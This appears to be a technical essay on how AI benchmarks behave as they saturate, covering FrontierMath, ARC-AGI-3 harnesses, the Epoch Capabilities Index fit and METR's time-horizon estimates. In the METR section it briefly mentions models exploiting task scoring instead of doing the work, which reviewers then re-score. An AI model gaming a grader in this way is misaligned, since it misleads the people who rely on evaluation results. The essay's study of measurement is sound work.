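In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from the choice of measure. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols of the answer were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the strict scoring. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

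Wei replied that for many tasks the strict measure is the one people care about, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' result, because the underlying skill can improve smoothly while its usefulness appears quite suddenly.

Changing the measure may not always remove the jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance level, even on a continuous measure, until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold. Charlie Snell and colleagues found the same year that fine-tuning small models on a task could reveal an ability that ordinary prompting did not, and could help predict when larger models would show it. A model can therefore score near zero while an ability is developing, but some abilities may really appear abruptly.

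FrontierMath scoring is all-or-nothing because a solver must give one final answer that a program can check. This helps explain how the Tier 4 record rose from near zero. If each problem is a chain of steps, the rise from 5% to 48% in ten months required the error rate per step to fall to about a quarter of its earlier level, or two halvings. The rise from 48% to 97.6% in four months required it to fall by a factor of about 30, or nearly five halvings. All-or-nothing scoring makes the second rise harder to explain, because the success rate on a chain of steps approaches 100% slowly as the error rate per step falls.

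The ordinary S-curve gives a similar result. The record rose by about 0.29 logits a month from July 2025 to May 2026, then by 0.95 a month until September. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 74% in September. The online post that compared a benchmark to a sensor estimates that going from 50% to 95% on Tier 4 would take nine months at 1.6 ECI points a month. The record covered slightly more than that distance in the four months from May to September.

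Chance cannot explain the gap, because 97.6% on just over 40 problems means one failure, and a model with a true rate of 75% would almost never do so well. Selection against the models of 2025 is probably not the cause either, since most of its effect should have worn off by May 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problems in June, so the scores from May and September are not fully comparable. But even if three in ten of the original problems had been impossible, the monthly gain in logits would still have more than doubled. These three causes therefore don't fully explain the last jump on Tier 4, and a real acceleration in AI progress in mathematics is a reasonable explanation for the rest. OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra set the record, rounds the score to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

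### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, or environment, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has levels of increasing difficulty, and the player must finish each level to reach the next.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *VISTA* (2026), which introduces a visual harness for models, gives the official formula for a completed level:

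level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the upper-median number among people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. An unfinished level scores zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that, because the ratio is squared, a model that needs twice as many actions as people keeps only 25% of the credit. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

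Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. A model that finishes only the first two levels, in as many actions as a human, scores 3/15, or 20%, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 5%. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. To save money, the ARC Prize Foundation stops a run once the model has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

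Under these rules, a model that can solve some levels may still score near zero. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each level it reaches and uses twice as many actions as people. Its expected score on a five-level game is about 0.5%, the same as the record in March 2026. If it had an 88% chance and played as efficiently as people, it would score about 63%, roughly the record in September. Between these two cases, the score rises by 5.8 logits, but the chance of solving a level rises by only 3.4 logits.

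The efficiency penalty may have mattered less than this example assumes. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people to solve games, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a "binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. If that was already true in March, the record of 0.5% implies a 7% chance of solving each level, and the gain since then is about 4.6 logits. The models would then have improved twice as fast as they had on ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 1.5 times as fast under the example's assumption.

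Selection probably played a small part. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten human testers completed it and random play almost never solved a level, whether or not frontier models failed it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The shape of the rise is consistent with steady progress from a very low start. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The second gain was about seven times as large as the first in percentage points, but each was 3.0 logits. The overall record also rose by about one logit a month from March to July and again from July to early September. The three causes don't explain why the pace was so fast from the beginning.

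### One model, two harnesses

The harness, the software around the model, may partly explain why scores start near zero and then jump. On the foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

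OpenAI ran the public games with the reasoning kept and with a summary in place of the deleted history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model is better than its official score, but the foundation later ran a similar comparison itself. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own methods of preserving reasoning and compressing long conversations. GPT-6 Astra got these scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't publish:

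| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, so memory mattered more than deliberation. The low scores of earlier models therefore reflected both weak play and an inability to remember what they had learned. A model that writes better notes can escape that floor quickly, because its progress in one level helps it in the next. ARC Prize observed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, with its own shorthand for rules and plans. Some of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may therefore reflect better note-taking rather than better reasoning about games.

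The foundation defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike and because, in its view, a general intelligence should cope without special help. It also has evidence that special help can produce misleading scores. In a variant of one game, a harness that researchers had tailored to some of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the same harness left it at 0.0%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes from such results that models are not limited by their ability to see the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception affects scores more than planning does. These results don't settle the disagreement, because the games may make different demands. The Provider Adapter is less vulnerable to the criticism that it is tailored to the games, since it uses general features of OpenAI's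 products, and the foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses.

Comparing scores from different harnesses produces a much larger jump than either harness shows on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra's scores at five reasoning-effort settings all lie within about 3 points of one another on the Provider Adapter, so that version of the test can no longer measure how much reasoning effort helps. On the Standard harness, scores at the same settings differ by up to 45 points.

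## How composite capability indices bend as their benchmarks saturate

Combining many benchmarks into one index can make the ceiling of any single benchmark less important, depending on how the analyst combines them.

### A plain average

The simplest way to build an index is to average the scores. Suppose an index averages four tests with the same slope but different difficulties. The best model has a logit of 3 on the easiest test, 2 and 1 on the next two, and 0 on the hardest. Its capability then rises one logit at a time.

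| | Logits on the four tests | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 76.6% | |
| After one step | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 88.7% | 12.1 points |
| After two steps | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 95.2% | 6.6 points |
| After three steps | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 98.1% | 2.9 points |

The three steps are equal, but the last adds only a quarter as much to the average as the first. This slowdown is hard to predict from the starting average of 77%, which seems to leave the index plenty of room to rise.

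Averaging the logits would solve the problem in this example, because the average would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. It doesn't work well on real data, because a perfect score has an infinite logit and few models have been run on all the same tests. A strong model run only on hard tests could have a lower average than a weak one run only on easy tests.

### How Epoch AI fits its index

Ho and colleagues designed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around both problems. It assumes that every score follows the S-curve σ(α(C − D)), with one capability C for each model and one difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. The fit starts with only the scores and estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, in four steps.

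1. Collect the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.
2. Start from a neutral guess, with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. Predict all the scores from these values and adjust the values until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares. Ho and colleagues added a small penalty on large values, known as regularisation. Without it, a model that got everything right would have no finite best estimate, since a higher C would always fit slightly better.
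4. Fix the scale. Doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every C and D. The scores therefore can't determine the size of a unit or the position of zero. Ho and colleagues settled both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

The fit estimates 253 numbers: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less two that are fixed. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index stretches the same kind of scale to put these models at 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 index points. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points.

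Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit for the live index, keeping the same S-curve. The new fit produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best value, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval.

### Why the index is meant to survive saturation

Epoch AI launched the index as "saturation-proof", according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Some scores in an early edition of Epoch AI's data show three mathematics benchmarks replacing one another in turn, linked by models scored on two of them.

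| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 116 | 82% | 3% | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| o1-mini | 137 | | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates the three weakest models, but it would be useless for comparing o1-mini with GPT-5. OTIS Mock AIME separates those two easily, but GPT-5 is close to its limit. FrontierMath still has most of its range left at GPT-5's level. No model in the table has a score on all three benchmarks, but the fit makes it possible to compare Llama 2-7B with GPT-5.

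The method also reduces the influence of saturated tests automatically. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's pull on the estimate of C is proportional to the square of the S-curve's steepness at the model's score s:

pull ∝ (α · s(1 − s))²

Leaving α aside, this is 0.0625 at a score of 50% and about 0.0023 at 95%, so the pull is about 28 times smaller at 95%. As a commenter on *a benchmark is a sensor* points out, educational testers use the same idea when they plot how much information a test item provides about people at each level of ability.

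The live index discounts high scores less severely because it assigns them less noise than scores in the middle. The pull is then proportional to α²·s(1 − s), so it is only about 5 times smaller at 95% than at 50%.

GSM8K shows why some discount is necessary. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini all scored 91% or 92% on it, although their index values were 119.8, 125.7 and 126.1. The fit distinguishes these models almost entirely by their scores on other benchmarks, whereas a plain average would give GSM8K as much weight as any other test.

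### When too few tests have room

The discount helps only while some benchmarks are still well below their ceilings. If every benchmark were close to its ceiling, the fit would have to estimate capability from small differences among high scores.

Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that exceeded 90% on all but three of its tests would get no index value. That would leave a gap in the record, which is safer than a false plateau.

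Long before that point, the estimates should become less certain. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. The latter is more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Saturation is only one possible reason for the wider interval. Epoch AI measures all the intervals relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values it fixes, so uncertainty tends to grow with distance from these two. GPT-4, which scores below both, has an interval more than 9 points wide.

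Saturation can also change what the index measures. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Under the live index's assumptions, Tier 4 influences the index about 2.4 times less at 88% than at 50%, and about 11 times less at GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. As models master mathematics, the index depends more on skills they have not mastered, such as long programming tasks or computer use.

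If models are improving faster in mathematics than in other skills, this shift would slow the index even though no skill had slowed down. If the other skills are improving faster, it would speed the index up. The shift matters because a single number does not fully capture capability. Greg Burnham, a colleague of Ho's, found a second pattern in the scores besides general capability and called it "Claudiness", after the Claude models' typical mix of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics.

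Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would double its influence on the index, because the fit uses each benchmark's overall score, not results on individual questions. The live index includes two groups of FrontierMath tiers and two generations of ARC-AGI as separate benchmarks. When related benchmarks saturate together, the index loses more than one source of information at once.

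### Hidden ceilings pull the estimate down

Faulty items cause a different problem, because the fit treats every score as though 100% were possible. If faults hold a test at 90%, the S-curve gives

C = D + ln(0.9/0.1)/α ≈ D + 2.2/α

however capable the model is. The error depends on the slope. Epoch AI gives slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, and a difficulty of 145.4 for both. If each had a hidden ceiling of 90%, the strongest possible score would correspond to an index value of about 156 on ARC-AGI and 173 on WeirdML. A model with a true value of 174 would look 18 points too weak on the steeper test.

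Other benchmarks in an index limit the error that a saturated one introduces. In an invented example, a model's capability is 4 logits above the difficulty of an easy test and equal to the difficulty of a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model should score 98% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, but a tenth of the easy test's items are faulty, so it scores 88% there. If the difficulties and slopes are known, a least-squares fit to both scores underestimates the model's capability by only about 0.03 logits.

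Under the live index's assumptions, the error is about 0.25 logits if scores typically vary by 10 percentage points in the middle of the range. The live fit assumes very little noise near 98%, so the missing 10 points count as strong evidence that the model is weaker. This assumption makes high scores more informative, but it also makes the fit more vulnerable to hidden ceilings. In practice the fit also estimates the slopes, and a flatter curve for the faulty test can absorb part of the error.

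Epoch AI corrects for known ceilings by rescaling scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100% and random guessing counts as zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The original FrontierMath had an error rate of 40% on Tier 4 and 43% on the other tiers. The highest possible score on the old Tier 4 is therefore 60%, so a raw score of 30% counts as 50%. If a model has results on both the old and the corrected FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the corrected ones in the fit.

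This removes much of the distortion, but it can't correct for flaws that nobody has found, and it assumes that models fail every flawed item. Models passed some of the flawed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and some of the flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam. When models pass flawed items, dividing by the share of sound items raises the scores too much, and progress looks faster than it was.

Epoch AI also treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, because its noise formula doesn't work for a perfect score. This limit is too high to matter much. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an index value 33 points above the test's difficulty.

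### Hard new tests can push it up

Benchmarks that almost every model fails can bend the index the other way if, as Ho and colleagues suspect, the fit overestimates their difficulty. The estimates for these benchmarks are also much less certain.

Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty has little effect while all the scores on it are near zero, because such scores have little influence on the index. But if the fit has placed the benchmark 10 points too high, the first model to score 50% on it looks up to 10 points stronger than it is, although its other scores reduce the error. Once more models score well, Epoch AI can estimate the difficulty better, and the early index values change.

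Epoch AI refits its index to all the data together each time and warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. OpenAI's o1 had a value of 140.7 in an early edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two, so the revision can't be attributed to new benchmarks alone. Two points is about seven weeks of progress, so measuring a rate within one edition is safer than subtracting an old published value from a new one.

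### What the record shows

Epoch AI says the frontier has advanced linearly by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year. One way to look for a bend is to divide the frontier values in a single edition into three periods.

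| Period | First and last record | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| August to December 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) to GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 7.4 | 15.0 |

These rates are slightly above 14 because they use only the first and last record in each period, while Epoch AI fitted a line through all the records. The rates are almost identical, although several benchmarks in the index came close to their ceilings during this time.

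The strongest evidence of a bend came in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, followed in July by GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. The record had risen by less than a point in three months, compared with nearly 4 points at the usual rate, and all four models' uncertainty intervals overlapped. It was reasonable to suspect that the index was running out of hard tests.

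The pause ended in September, when Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The index had risen by 14.5 points a year since GPT-5.5 Pro, so a single release made up the whole shortfall. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 24 points in about 15 months, or roughly 19 a year. The two latest values come from later editions of the index than those in the table, so part of the increase could be due to refitting, or to new benchmarks whose difficulty Epoch AI has overestimated. But the values show no downward bend of the kind saturation would cause.

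The clearest bend in the longer record is also upward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, after a nearly flat stretch that began with GPT-4.

A steady line is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because hidden ceilings could have cancelled out an acceleration in capability during 2026. The record rules out a large net slowdown in the index, but it can't show how much faster the index would have risen with perfect benchmarks.

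### One curve for every test

The method assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of curve, with only the difficulty and slope varying, but this need not be true. Lewis's objection to scales of capability applies here too, since a shared S-curve is only one possible way to translate scores into capability.

A test with two very different kinds of item can break the assumption. Suppose half the items are easy and the other half are 8 logits harder. As a model's capability rises from 2 to 6 logits above the easy items' difficulty, its score rises only from 44% to 56%, because it has already solved most of the easy half and can't yet solve most of the hard half. A single S-curve fitted to the test's 5% and 95% points would show this four-logit gain as about one logit. Progress would appear to stall in the middle of the scale, far from any ceiling.

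Ho and colleagues themselves tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and compared how well each shape predicted scores left out of the fit. The S-curve had an R² of 0.864 and the line had 0.868, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The data therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either shape.

The two shapes differ most near a benchmark's ceiling. Going from 90% to 95% takes the same capability gain as going from 50% to 55% on the straight line, but 3.7 times as much on the S-curve. When a score rises on a nearly saturated test, an index built on straight lines would therefore show a smaller gain than one built on S-curves, and an analyst might mistake the difference for a slowdown.

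A related objection is that one number can't place every test-taker on a common scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the data and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Because no single difficulty fits such a benchmark, the post gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. Using one number is a serious problem for comparing AI with people, but less of one for tracking AI models over time, since the same tests tend to be hard for all of them.

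The best reply to these objections is the close match with METR's time horizons, which were not used to fit the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on a random 60% or so of the models, and their R² of 0.85 comes from predicting the horizons of the rest. The same test using only GPQA Diamond scores gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average.

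Some benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of these had more than 13 models in common with METR's data. It is much easier to get a high R² with so few points.

The rate of progress doesn't depend heavily on particular benchmarks either. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Models looked 0.12 units stronger on benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their own publicity than on those they had not. That is about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

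This evidence supports the index as a rough measure across several generations of models, but it is less convincing near a ceiling. Capability and time horizons both rose greatly, and two measures that rise together will usually have a high R², even if one of them bends slightly at the top. Ho and colleagues also chose the test models at random, so most of them fell between models used to fit the line. The test therefore provides little evidence about models stronger than any used in the fit.

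The index's recent rate of 14 points a year offers a somewhat stricter check. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so at that rate horizons should double about every 4.3 months. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate by METR researchers of about 4 months for the period since 2024. If the shared curve had seriously compressed the top of the scale, the index would have implied a noticeably slower doubling.

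This check has become less useful because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks in the live index. Some agreement between the two measures is therefore built in.

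## What happens to time-horizon estimates at the end of the task suite

METR's time horizon, like the ECI, has no maximum value, but the longest tasks in the suite limit what METR can measure. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, and small choices in the analysis start to change the estimate by hours. The estimate becomes very uncertain and tends to be too high. A chart of horizons can still show a plateau, usually because of how people plot models whose horizons are too long for the suite to measure well.

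### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as 4 hours long, rather than the 5 hours an ordinary average would give. If METR has no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the length.

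METR leaves failed human attempts out when it calculates how long a task takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, reports 558 human attempts at tasks longer than a minute, of which 286 succeeded. Ignoring failures probably makes the recorded lengths too short, because someone who fails after ten hours has shown that the task takes them more than ten hours. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

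Next, the AI model attempts every task several times, typically eight in the results from early 2026. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and for tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human level. METR also looks for attempts in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and reviewers decide whether to re-score them.

METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

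p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes people, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the S-curve used for benchmarks, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people take.

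For each model separately, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It maximises

Σ w · [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

over all the tasks, where S is the share of attempts that the model passed and w is the task's weight. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, and a task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much.

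METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families from the suite at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons.

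### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The same curve gives the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. The logit of 80% is ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4, so

β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4

t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, 1/β is about 1.67 and (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

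An 80% horizon ten times shorter than the 50% horizon is unusual. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, which greatly affects its estimated 50% horizon.

### The tasks in TH1.1

TH1.1, METR's task suite for its measurements in the first half of 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short and exist mainly to measure early models. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. An eight-hour task in the original suite was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

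METR counts only 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and it has times from people who successfully completed them for only five. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

The table gives the success rates that the fitted curve predicts for h = 12 hours and β = 0.6.

| Task length for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
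| 1 hour | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 470 hours | 10% |

METR would need tasks of about 470 hours to see such a model fail nine times out of ten. Its suite ends at 30 hours, where the model should still succeed more than a third of the time. Almost all of METR's data therefore covers the upper part of the curve.

### When a model passes most of the long tasks

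Suppose that all 31 long tasks took people exactly 16 hours and that METR already knew the slope. If the model passes a share q of them, the formula gives

h = 16 · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

| Long tasks passed | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 31 | 18 hours | 17 hours |
| 19 of 31 | 34 hours | 25 hours |
| 22 of 31 | 71 hours | 39 hours |
| 25 of 31 | 173 hours | 67 hours |
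| 31 of 31 | no upper limit | no upper limit |

With the flatter slope, passing three more tasks nearly doubles the horizon, equivalent to about four months of progress at the recent pace. Passing another three doubles it again. Near the ceiling, this estimate stretches gains that a percentage score would compress. A model that passed every task would have no finite estimate.

Faulty tasks would cap the estimate: if six of the 31 tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 25, and with β = 0.6 the estimate could never exceed 173 hours. The problem is worse at high success rates. METR says it does not publish 99% horizons because, if faulty tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. It estimates that a sound measurement would need about 300 very different tasks at each length.

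A real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which make the estimated slope more stable, but the long tasks still strongly affect the result. Eight attempts at one task give far less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, because outcomes on the same task tend to be similar. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

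The intervals around time-horizon estimates widened as models approached the end of the task suite. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress.

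### Claude Opus 4.6 under different assumptions

In a note of 20 March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depended on its analysis choices. It focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and was closest to the end of the suite. The table gives the main results. Some of the figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes in the note.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
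|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The standard fit in the first row already includes a correction. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep slopes more strongly than METR intended, a form of regularisation. This made the estimated horizons too short for weak models and too long for strong ones, so progress looked slightly too fast. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

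The second row shows the effect of careless mistakes. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's task results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A surprising failure on an easy task can lengthen the estimated time horizon. If the curve gives the model a 99.9% chance on a task and the model fails, that failure adds as much to the fit's loss as ten failures on tasks with a 50% chance. Flattening the curve reduces the loss by lowering the predicted success on easy tasks. A flatter curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at a longer task. The original and altered curves cross at about five and a half hours, where both predict about 61% success. Tasks of 100 hours would separate them well, because the flatter curve predicts 22% success there and the other predicts 9%, but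 TH1.1 has no tasks that long.

METR also tried curves of other shapes. One allowed a small chance of failure even on the easiest tasks, others fell away more gently at the ends, and some followed the data without assuming a formula. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the estimated 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the estimated 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared the methods by leaving out each family of tasks in turn and checking how well each method predicted the results on it. The standard curve with one slope for all models predicted them best. With that method, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the published figure. Giving each model its own slope apparently adds more noise than information, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate.

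### A handful of research tasks

The instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

RE-Bench accounts for almost all of that drop. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Opus 4.6 may have seen the solutions during training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 may also be especially good at this kind of work, since these tasks all involve optimising something and it did well on similar tasks elsewhere.

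METR leans towards the second explanation, which would make 12 hours a legitimate result for this suite. But a different, equally reasonable selection of long tasks could then have given 7 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve.

### Errors in the lengths of tasks

One person's completion time is a poor guide to a task's length. METR estimates that 80% of completion times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4.

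Errors in task length do not cancel out at the end of the suite, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths include some whose lengths METR overestimated. If METR records a 10-hour task as a 24-hour task, every model that passes it gets credit for a 24-hour task. Length errors also weaken the measured relation between length and success, which flattens the curve.

To estimate how much errors in the task lengths raise the time horizon, METR added more random error, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of error, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, doubling the variance of the errors raised the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, so removing them should lower it by about 36%. The effect of the added error ranged from no change to a 150% increase, and METR warns against relying on the exact correction.

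A cruder check treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. METR takes this as evidence that badly overestimated task lengths do not explain the long horizons. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a horizon above eight hours in this test is longer than every task in the altered data, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

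Most of these errors raise the newest models' 50% horizons by flattening the curve. The old penalty, careless mistakes on easy tasks and errors in task lengths all do this. The suite has many tasks that a strong model usually passes and few that it usually fails, so flattening the upper part of the curve moves its 50% point to longer tasks, but it usually lowers the 80% horizon.

Estimates for weaker models are less affected. For example, errors in task lengths made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If an error raises only the latest model's estimate, recent progress looks faster than it was, and a later measurement with longer tasks may then look like a slowdown.

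### At the edge of the suite

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. On the same day, it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

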